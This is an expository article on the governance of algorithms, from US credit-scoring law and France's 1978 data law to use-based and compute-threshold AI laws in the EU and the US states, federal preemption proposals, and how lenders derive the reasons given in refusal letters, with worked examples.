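# The governance of algorithms and what recent AI governance proposals take from it

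## How governing algorithms became a policy idea

The governance of algorithms is the body of laws, standards, company rules and public oversight that societies use to control software that makes or shapes decisions about people. It began with the regulation of American credit files in 1970 and has since spread to hiring, welfare, medicine, share trading, search engines and social media. Since 2022, legislators have drawn on it to regulate general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and converse. Most of the older instruments were developed for software that did one thing, so they fit these models unevenly.

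*Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet* (Latzer and Just, 2020) defines algorithms broadly, as "problem-solving mechanisms". Law usually regulates algorithmic systems rather than the bare procedure. An algorithmic system is software that ranks, scores, selects or decides, together with the data and the organisation around it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019) makes much the same distinction. A credit score of 580, for example, affects an applicant only when a bank applies a rule to it, such as refusing everyone below 600. Automated decision-making means using an algorithmic system to make, or materially shape, a decision about a person.

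Governance *by* algorithms means that software steers people, as when a search engine determines which pages a reader sees first. Governance *of* algorithms means that people shape and control that software. Latzer and Just connect the two by noting that research on how software affects people identifies the risks that give policymakers reasons to act. *Algorithmic governance*, an encyclopedic article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, traces the idea to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", which placed software beside law, markets and social norms as a force that regulates behaviour. In 2013 the publisher Tim O'Reilly promoted "algorithmic regulation" for its efficiency. The critic Evgeny Morozov objected that handing a contested question to a technical system removes it from politics.

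Nearly every law on the subject refers to a developer, who builds a model or system, and a deployer, who puts it to use on people or in a product. A bank that writes its own scoring formula is both, while a hospital that buys a triage tool is only a deployer. Dividing these roles causes problems because the developer knows how the system works while the deployer knows whom it affects. The Parliament study counts this among the obstacles to accountability, since a system's parts and data sources may not all be under one organisation's control.

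### How the two kinds of model are made

A predictive system is a model built for one defined task, and credit scoring is the classic case. Regulation B, the US rule that implements the lending discrimination law of 1974, defines a credit scoring system, in the text that Lexaris reproduces, as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically" from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. To build one, a lender collects records of old loans, each showing what the lender knew at the time of application and whether the borrower repaid. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best separate the good loans from the bad. The Federal Reserve (1976) described the result as points for key questions, weighted by past experience with applicants. In its simplest form the score is a sum,

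S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is an answer on the application form and each w is its weight. The lender picks a cut-off and refuses applicants who fall below it. Newer systems replace the sum with more elaborate functions, but the arrangement stays the same: known inputs, one output, and an event some months or years later that shows whether the prediction was right. The lender can also keep back part of the old records and check the formula on loans that played no part in setting the weights.

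A general-purpose model starts without such a task. The developer gathers a very large body of text and code, often with images, and sets up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The developer trains the network by showing it a passage, having it predict the next fragment, and adjusting the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns grammar, facts and programming because these improve its predictions. The developer then trains it further on example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions, until it follows instructions. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP, as a rough measure of capability. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, though each law sets the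 threshold differently.

Nobody has to specify a task such as lending, diagnosis or recruitment during that process. The deployer supplies the task afterwards, through written instructions, extra training or a connection to other software. The same model can draft letters for one customer and sort job applications for another, and its developer may not know about either use.

### From credit files to frontier models

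The US Congress acted first, with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Act covered companies that compile files on borrowers, and gave people notice when a report had counted against them and a way to dispute errors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covered lenders' decisions. It first banned discrimination on grounds of sex or marital status, and Congress added other grounds in 1976. The Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) summarises the Act as barring creditors from discriminating based on sex, race, colour, religion, national origin, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance.

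These rules applied to the scoring formula itself. The Federal Reserve (2010) testified that a lender may not use a scoring system that considers race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A system may consider age only if it is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The Federal Reserve's 1976 circular, issued nearly half a century before the EU's AI Act, had already set out how the law limited the weight a statistical model could give to age. If a lender's formula gives its best mark for age to applicants between 55 and 60, an applicant of 65 must receive at least as good a mark.

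France's data law of 6 January 1978 addressed computing in general. Its opening article, in the text of the Sénat, requires computing to serve every citizen and not to harm human identity, human rights, private life or public and individual liberties. Article 2 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. The rule for public bodies and private firms was looser. In the version that the Sénat passed at first reading, they could not make automated processing the *sole* basis of a decision assessing a person's behaviour. That qualifier allows any procedure in which an official adds a signature, and it survives in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's present privacy law. The 1978 law also created a regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). Its *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980)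 already contains a chapter on comparative law and accounts of study visits to Sweden and the United States.

The first rules on a ranking algorithm concerned airline tickets. In the early 1980s, US travel agents booked flights through computer reservation systems that airlines owned. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that before 1984 the screens listed the owner's flights first. It also found that in many metropolitan markets one system, usually United's Apollo or American Airlines' Sabre, accounted for more than 70 percent of booked revenue. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's economic regulator, banned biased listings in 1984.

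According to the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), a federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1985 and the Department readopted them with changes in 1992. The Department let most of them lapse in January 2004 because the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites. It kept the ban on biased displays for six more months because it thought the systems would otherwise probably start to favour some airlines at once. A disclosure rule followed in 2016. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016) allows a site to favour particular carriers if a notice at the top of every results page discloses this.

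The Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the French approach across Europe. According to a government bill before the Assemblée nationale, France had "largely" helped to inspire the directive. Article 15 protected people from automated decisions about matters such as their performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct.

Scholars returned to the subject in the 2010s. The credit laws had dealt with false entries in a file, but Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, two American law professors, worried about the inferences drawn from it. In *The Scored Society* (2014) they argued that automated prediction should be subject to due process, the procedural protection that people have against the state. Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) attacked the secrecy of scoring and ranking in finance and online search. In the same year Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computational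 journalism, described how reporters could reverse-engineer an algorithm to expose its workings. Outsiders can often do this by varying the inputs and recording the outputs.

Legislation followed quickly. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and applied it from May 2018. France passed its Digital Republic law in 2016, the same year ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. New York City appointed a task force to examine the city's automated systems, and the Canadian government developed an impact assessment, a structured written analysis of the harms a system is likely to cause, completed before the system is used. A 2019 EU regulation required online platforms to tell business users the main parameters behind their rankings, some 35 years after the airline rules. Britain set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and Germany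 set up a parliamentary inquiry. Meanwhile, two welfare failures, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, showed how automated systems could harm poor families by treating them as suspects. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, whose first draft sorted systems by their intended use.

Nearly all this work was about software built for specific tasks. In 2020, Latzer and Just described the AI in the internet services they discussed as "weak/narrow", made to solve "well-defined application problems". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and soon the systems legislators cared about most no longer fit that description. The final AI Act of 2024 added a chapter on general-purpose models, and in 2025 California and New York passed laws on frontier models and catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or comparably extreme damage.

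### Two early menus of options

Before that turn, two publications had set out most of the available options. In *Governance of algorithms*, Saurwein, Just and Latzer (2015) listed nine risks, including manipulation, discrimination and abuse of market power, and looked for measures against each, ranging from market solutions to state intervention.

| Who acts | Examples from the time | Main limits |
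|---|---|---|
| Users and suppliers in the market | Anonymity tools such as Tor; DuckDuckGo, a search engine that collects no user data | Users rarely notice the risk; markets are concentrated; a service without personalisation may be less useful and stay small |
| A single company | Company principles, internal quality checks, complaint offices | Restraint costs money and may bring little in return |
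| An industry | A common opt-out page for targeted advertising; warning systems on stock exchanges | The industries differ too much, and newcomers often reject established schemes |
| Industry and state together | Certification and privacy seals in data protection | Hardly any examples exist elsewhere |
| The state | Article 15 of the 1995 directive; competition inquiries into Google; research funding | Law cannot easily prescribe "objectivity", and the effects of intervention are hard to predict |

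Their most useful idea is the "transparency dilemma", which explains why companies disclose little about their algorithms. A firm that publishes its ranking method helps both the people who want to game it and the rivals who want to copy it, so it has little reason to do so voluntarily. Concern for reputation only partly offsets this. Amazon deals with the public and has an image to protect, whereas a data broker that sells to other businesses can go almost unnoticed.

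Saurwein and colleagues concluded that no single instrument would be enough and that governments needed to combine several. A user who wants privacy, for example, depends on someone to supply the tools and on a public body to hear complaints. They sorted measures by type and reasoned about their limits, but they did not measure whether any of them reduced harm, and they conceded that little was known about the effects. They found no measures against two of the nine risks. One was damage to people's cognitive capabilities, and the other was the loss of human control over technology, which they called heteronomy. In discussing the limits of state action, they gave artificial intelligence as an example of an "uncontrollability" with few precedents. Ten years later, loss of human control was a main concern of frontier AI policy.

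The Parliament study used the same range of options, from market to state, but was more critical of market solutions, which it judged mostly ineffective. Large advertisers such as Unilever and Procter & Gamble had pushed Google and Facebook to stop placing their advertisements beside racist or terrorist material, but only after public embarrassment. The study considered government purchasing more promising because an agency can write conditions into a tender, although a later government may remove them to save money. It doubted that the GDPR would suffice, and expected the first international technical standards to take between eighteen months and four years.

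The first of the study's four policy options is to raise public awareness. Schools would teach how algorithmic decisions work, short standard notices similar to nutrition labels would accompany those decisions, and journalists who reverse-engineer software in the public interest would get technical help and protection from copyright claims. For the public sector, the study recommends algorithmic impact assessments with public comment, access for outside researchers, regular renewal, and a right to challenge an agency that ignores the problems people raise. It also proposes a permanent international forum and warns against trade agreements that would keep source code from investigators. Japan and the United States had both proposed such clauses at the World Trade Organization.

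The remaining option, a specialised regulator combined with legal liability, is the most original. The regulator would grade systems by factors such as the scale of use and whether the consequences can be undone. Severe and irreversible effects would require a full impact assessment. For irreversible effects of medium severity, the provider would accept strict liability, which means paying for harm without proof of fault, and could reduce its liability by having the system certified. For low-risk uses, the study favours letting firms disclose less in exchange for greater liability. This trade is sensible where a court can put a price on the damage and the firm can pay it, a limit the study recognises by reserving full assessment for severe, irreversible effects.

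### What companies offered

Industry had its own proposals, most of them for voluntary measures. Google announced an ethics board in 2014. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who wrote a popular book on big data, suggested that firms employ "algorithmists", in-house specialists who would oversee data operations and hear complaints. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that by 2019 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had all introduced or announced tools for detecting bias, and some had published principles for AI. A small auditing industry had also appeared, including a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

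The study cast doubt on much of this. Companies tended to act after a news story or a government inquiry, and spending on transparency remained small compared with investment in the technology. Professional bodies such as the ACM and the IEEE had codes of conduct for software engineers, but programmers, unlike doctors, need no licence, and many don't belong to an association that could discipline them. The principles used phrases such as "value alignment" and "judicial transparency", which give an engineer little help with a particular decision.

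Pressure from staff sometimes achieved more. After Google employees protested against Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon, the company published a code of ethics for its AI work and dropped plans to renew the contract. Amazon employees made similar demands over the sale of face recognition to police. Such campaigns depend on workers who are hard to replace and journalists who will listen, and outsiders have no right to demand help from either.

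### Five conditions behind the older instruments

Judging from the history, five circumstances made these instruments workable, though no statute lists them. Credit scoring has all five, which helps explain why so much of the law developed there.

The Federal Reserve could say how a formula may treat age because everyone knew what the formula was for. With a general-purpose model, the regulator must either wait for a deployer to choose a task or write rules for abilities that may serve thousands of tasks. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) says that the people who first wrote rules for data had "a stable object" in mind, a stored record with an owner and a known location, whereas newer systems keep producing information and acting on it.

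Notice and appeal require an identifiable person who was affected. A rejected borrower is easy to identify. The airline rules meet this condition only loosely, because travellers who bought the worse flight seldom knew it. Rival airlines did know, and eleven of them brought a complaint. If someone uses a model to attack a power grid, the people harmed may never have dealt with the developer or the deployer.

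Regulators could measure the outcomes of credit scoring and airline reservation systems, because borrowers repay or default and a flight appears at the top of the screen or on the third page. They could therefore compare what a system did with what the rule required. A general-purpose model is first trained to predict the next fragment of text, and how well it does this is a poor guide to whether its medical advice is sound or its code is secure. Testers have to choose which behaviours to sample, and they may miss an important one.

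The Equal Credit Opportunity Act holds a single operator accountable, the creditor, who cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the formula. A product built on a general-purpose model may involve the model's developer, a company that adapted the model, another that built the application and a customer who wrote the instructions. If the developer has published the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training produced, anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model without asking the developer.

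The older laws could act after the event because the harm they dealt with could be at least partly repaired. A lender can reconsider an application, an agency can repay a benefit with interest, and a court can award damages, though repair is often late and partial, as it was for the families in the Dutch scandal. Frontier AI laws cover mass casualties, among other harms. The Parliament study's exchange of disclosure for liability would not work for mass casualties, because no firm could pay the damages and many of the people entitled to them would be dead.

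## Whether the law covers uses or models

A law on algorithmic systems has to define which systems it covers, and legislators can choose between two kinds of test. A use-based test depends on the task a system is used for, such as deciding who gets a loan. A model-based test depends on how the developer made the model, usually on how much computing the training took, regardless of what people later do with it.

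Whether a law covers uses or models also determines who has duties and when they begin. Under a use-based law, duties begin when someone uses a system for a listed task, so most fall on the deployer, or on a developer who sells the product for that task. A model-based law puts duties on the developer, often before anyone outside the company has used the model. The difference matters little for a credit-scoring formula, which has one known purpose, but a great deal for a general-purpose model.

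### Tests based on use

In 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government, proposed regulating algorithms at five levels based on their potential for harm. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, algorithms with negligible potential for harm (level 1) would face no extra rules. At levels 2 and 3, regulators could require measures such as risk assessments, audits or approval before use. Algorithms with serious potential for harm (level 4) would be continuously supervised, and those at level 5 would be banned. The Commission wanted the EU to enact the scheme as a regulation, and the first draft of the AI Act also graded systems by risk.

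Someone has to assign each system a level, but the right level for a general-purpose model depends on how it is used. The same model might deserve level 1 when it writes birthday verses and level 4 when it helps decide who gets a kidney transplant. Defining a rule by what a device can do also causes problems. Linklaters cited a British proposal to ban equipment "capable of biometrically analysing those present in any public place", which would have made it a crime to take a picture with an iPhone.

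Colorado and California both have use-based rules on automated decision-making that take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning one about a person's access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. It excludes clerical uses. The output must be more than a negligible factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

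California's threshold is higher. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business makes a significant decision from the output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules leave out insurance and government benefits. They also leave out most small firms, because they apply only to businesses above the size thresholds in the state's privacy law, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. Colorado has no size threshold and includes nonprofits.

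### One hiring tool under both tests

Suppose a company buys a tool that compares job applications with the records of past employees and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter sees the score beside the application and decides whom to interview. One applicant scores 48. Both states' rules cover hiring, and the company is large enough for California's, so whether the rules apply depends on what the recruiter does with the score.

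| What the recruiter does | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below 60 without opening the applications | The Act applies | The rules apply |
| Reads the score and the application, then rejects the applicant | Draft rules presume that the Act applies; the employer can rebut this | The rules do not apply if the recruiter understands the score and has authority to decide |
| Reads both and interviews the applicant despite the score | No presumption, though the Act's own definition still governs | The rules do not apply, on the same condition |

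Colorado needs a presumption because nobody can observe what the recruiter would have decided without the score. In August 2026 the state's Department of Law proposed two versions of the test. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the stricter version would exempt only factors that are "trifling, trivial, or incidental." The law blog Byte Back (2026) judged that companies could more easily show they fell outside the other version, Standard 2. The Department chose Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October. Under that draft, a score is presumed to be a material influence if it concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome is consistent with it. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information.

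In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the presumption treats correlation as causation. A recruiter who reaches the same conclusion as the tool independently still triggers it, and a more accurate tool will trigger it more often. This is a fair description of the trigger, but the presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and the employer has the records. The employer could, for instance, have recruiters decide a sample of applications before seeing any scores and compare the results. The burden will fall hardest on employers who review applications carefully but keep no notes.

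In California, the recruiter in the middle row exempts the company from the rules. The *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) from the CPPA, the state's privacy regulator, also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency dropped that wording from the final definition, which the law firm Faegre Drinker called relatively narrow in *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The narrower test has the same weakness as the word "sole" in France's 1978 data law, since a company can avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. Requiring the reviewer to have knowledge and authority is better than requiring only a signature, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a recruiter with 300 applications analysed each one.

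A recruiter might instead paste the applications into a general chatbot and ask it to rank them. Colorado's Act excludes conversational technology if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and if its acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in them. A developer can therefore keep its chatbot outside the Act largely through the wording of its policy and advertising. The employer's position is less clear, because a recruiter who adopts the chatbot for ranking arguably "intends" that use. In that case, the employer would owe duties and the developer would not.

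The trade association CCIA (2026) asked Colorado to go further and presume that general-purpose tools fall outside the Act whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. For these tools, which have no fixed task, the presumption would bring Colorado close to California's test. California's agency, the CPPA, removed references to artificial intelligence from its rules, but it told a worried commenter that the rules still apply to AI that replaces a human decision.

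### How Colorado replaced its first AI law

Senate Bill 26-189 replaced a law that never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's original AI Act in May 2024 and in August 2025 signed a measure delaying its start until 30 June 2026, according to a timeline by the vendor GLACIS (2026). That Act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Taft, in *Colorado Act Legislation*, describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more consumer protection and groups worried about cost. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state.

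On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge went ahead, as Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and passed it by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May.

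The new Act still applies to consequential decisions, but it requires less of companies before harm occurs. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the legislature removed the duties to carry out impact assessments, adopt a risk management policy and report known risks of discrimination to the attorney general. The remaining requirements are mainly documentation, notices, and a right to correction and human review after an adverse decision. Because the 2024 Act never took effect, there is no evidence from Colorado on whether the assessments it required would have reduced discrimination or driven companies away.

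### Tests based on the model

The EU's AI Act has a model-based test alongside its use-based ones. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has additional duties to assess and reduce those risks. It may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users.

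California's SB 53, the frontier AI law of 2025, sets its compute threshold ten times higher. It applies to foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many tasks, if the training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, use the same compute threshold and also use revenue only to identify "large" developers. A revenue test spares universities and start-ups, but it measures a company's ability to comply and is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is.

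Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the compute. Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which it trains. For each token, the network needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

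C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and 36 percent of California's. A developer in San Francisco could therefore be required to assess systemic risk under EU law for a model that SB 53 does not cover. The developer would have to train a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

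The formula assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token. If our model used only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and obtain much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Compute is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it doesn't measure how people use the model. The hiring tool above needs so little compute that it would never reach such a threshold.

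### The case against regulating the model

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that legislators should use technical thresholds only as a last resort. It compares predictive AI with generative AI, its term for general-purpose models, and finds four differences that matter for law.

One difficulty is that generative models have such varied uses. Predictive systems for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help to make decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and due process, and one set of principles can cover them. A generative model can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code, which raises concerns about unsuitable material, invented citations and security holes. No single regulatory aim connects these concerns. The uses mostly share technical features, such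 as the model's size or its training compute, and rules built on those features are, in the paper's phrase, "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Predictive systems are also easier to evaluate than generative models. An evaluator can test a predictive system on held-back records, with a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and another evaluator can repeat the test. Evaluators of generative models rely on benchmarks that often bear little resemblance to real work, and a deployer's instructions or extra training can change the results. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, although that depends partly on who uses the model and how.

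Generative models also raise issues in areas of law that predictive systems seldom touched, including copyright, defamation and weapons control. These areas have different doctrines, specialists and levels of acceptable risk. Lawyers can argue about fair use after a work is published, but pathogen controls are meant to prevent harm before it occurs. A single AI statute may bypass the experts who know most about each problem.

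Finally, more companies stand between the developer and the harm when the model is generative. The maker of a predictive system often builds it together with the customer, and both know its purpose. The developer of a generative model often cannot foresee the final use, and American courts generally limit liability to foreseeable harm. They hold the supplier of a component liable if the component itself was defective or if the supplier substantially participated in building it into the product. After someone has retrained a model, it is hard for a court to separate the component from the product. Wang and colleagues still do not want to exempt the original developers, who are few, control access to their systems and have great market power.

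They also expect companies to design around technical rules. Their example is Aereo, which gave each subscriber a miniature antenna so that its television service would comply with an earlier copyright ruling. The US Supreme Court held in 2014 that the service infringed copyright anyway, because it did the same thing as a cable company.

Even so, the paper accepts technical thresholds under three conditions:

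- Regulating the use or the outcome is demonstrably impractical.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

### Harms that nobody can assign to a use in advance

Defenders of frontier AI laws can reply that some of the worst harms meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues largely agree, naming biological weapons and the loss of control over advanced systems as cases where a rule that waits for the harm may come too late. A use-based law has little effect on a person who wants to start an epidemic, because making biological weapons is already a crime and the attacker will not comply with requirements for notice or human review. If a model acts against its developer's wishes, there may be no deployer's decision to regulate. The developer can test the model and restrict access before release, but it cannot take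 back the weights once it has published them.

This reply supports duties on developers, but not any particular FLOP threshold. SB 53 uses its threshold to determine who must plan for catastrophic risk. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. If it misses a small model specially trained on biological data, the public loses a safeguard. Wang and colleagues worry about both errors, and give climate modelling as a harmless use that a threshold might cover. SB 53 avoids covering climate models because it applies only to broadly trained models. The EU can partly correct for missed models by designating some that fall below its threshold.

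The condition about risk is also hard to apply. Wang and colleagues want the harm to be "plausible and evidence-based", yet they acknowledge that catastrophic harms often have little or no historical data behind them. Legislators would have to wait for the first disaster if they insisted on documented cases, but could justify almost any rule if they accepted any plausible mechanism. Controlled trials of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work are a compromise, since they measure one step towards the harm without anyone suffering it.

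The paper instead proposes examining the whole "risk chain", the sequence of steps from a harmful intention to its result. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for biological material and license researchers. These controls may still work even if AI spreads knowledge, although Wang and colleagues warn that AI might find methods that use unrestricted materials. The approach suits biology because physical supplies pass through identifiable sellers. An attack on a computer network requires no such purchase, so restrictions on the model itself matter more there.

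Compute thresholds are therefore a defensible first filter for catastrophic risks, provided that regulators can revise them and can also regulate models below them. They do little to help the applicant who scored 48, because only a law that covers uses protects that person.

### Which laws Congress would displace

American proposals for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, have moved towards the same division. The first major attempt, which Congress considered in 2025, was a ten-year moratorium on state laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have stopped rules on uses such as hiring as well as rules on frontier models. The Senate removed it from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1.

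Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. On 26 November the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, published a letter opposing both that attempt and a planned executive order on preemption. Republicans then dropped the measure, which Senate majority leader John Thune called "controversial", according to the news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

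President Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and attach conditions to some broadband funding for states that had them. The order called for a federal bill and criticised Colorado's 2024 Act, which regulates uses of AI. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so the state laws stayed valid unless a court blocked them or Congress overrode them.

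In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate what happens after deployment, including how people offer and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to most affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would replace these with federal duties for frontier developers, with independent audits. It used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

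The boundary between development and use is less clear than the draft suggests. A state can regulate how a company offers a chatbot to children, for example, but the Future of Privacy Forum doubted whether it could still do so by requiring changes to the model's training. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing summaries of training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Colorado's new Act raises a similar question because it requires developers to tell deployers what categories of data they used to train a covered system. Colorado could argue that this is a rule about use, because the duty applies only when a developer offers the system for consequential decisions.

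Timing is also disputed. Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wanted Congress to leave state laws in place until the federal replacements were ready. If Congress overrode state rules for developers sooner, the use-based laws that states would keep could not fill the gap.

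Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, as Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, so the decision will fall to a new Congress, which meets in January 2027. President Trump, whose administration prefers light regulation, could still veto any bill, as Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, but not yet the full text, according to Targeted News Service. The state laws on frontier models remain in place, and the Colorado and California rules on automated decisions are due to start on 1 January.

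## Notice, explanation and human review for people affected by a decision

Suppose a woman applies to an American lender for a personal loan. The lender's formula gives her 580 points, and the lender refuses her because the cut-off is 600. For about fifty years, federal law has given applicants the right to know why they were refused. Later laws added rights to see and correct their data, to contest the outcome and to ask for a person to reconsider it.

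### The refusal letter

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. If the lender refuses credit, this adverse-action notice must either list the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender may not just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, since neither answer gives her anything to check. According to the official commentary on the rule, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's file, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the bureau's name, the credit score the lender used and a free copy of the file.

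An applicant who receives specific reasons may discover that the credit bureau has recorded someone else's missed payment under her name. She may also suspect discrimination if the reasons don't fit her circumstances. But the lender doesn't have to justify its formula to her. According to the commentary, a lender that scored the age of her car must give this as a reason even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

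In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders may not use algorithms so opaque that they cannot identify the specific reasons for refusing credit.

### How a lender extracts reasons from a formula

Suppose the lender's formula is

S = 640 + 10J − U − 30M + 4A,

where J is the applicant's years in her current job, U the percentage of her credit limits in use, M the number of payments she missed in the past two years, and A the age in years of her oldest account. She has four years in the job, uses 80 percent of her limits, missed two payments and opened her oldest account ten years ago:

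S = 640 + 40 − 80 − 60 + 40 = 580.

The largest deduction is not necessarily the main reason for a refusal, because most borrowers use some of their credit. The commentary to Regulation B suggests that the lender average the points on each factor for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, then list the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. Suppose those applicants average three years in the job, use of 50 percent of their credit limits, 1.5 missed payments and a seven-year-old account, which gives 603 points. She scored 30 points below them on credit use and 15 below on missed payments, but 10 above on her job and 12 above on her oldest account. The letter should therefore list credit use first and missed payments second. The commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants, which can change the order.

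In more complex models, the effect of one answer depends on the others, so lenders can use Shapley values, a method from game theory. The software starts from a baseline applicant, substitutes the real applicant's answers one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in score that each answer causes. For the simple formula above, with the applicants who just passed as the baseline, this gives the same 30 and 15 points.

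A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that changes the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018) as a way to explain a decision without disclosing the model. Our applicant needs 20 more points. If the score is linear, the lender divides those 20 points by a factor's weight to find how much that factor alone would have to change. To compare changes measured in different units, such as years and percentages, the lender also divides each change by the factor's typical spread among applicants.

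| Factor | Her value | Value that passes | New score | Change ÷ typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limits in use | 80% | 60% | 600 | 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | 610 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.0 |
| Years in current job | 4 | 6 | 600 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 years | 15 years | 600 | 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 |

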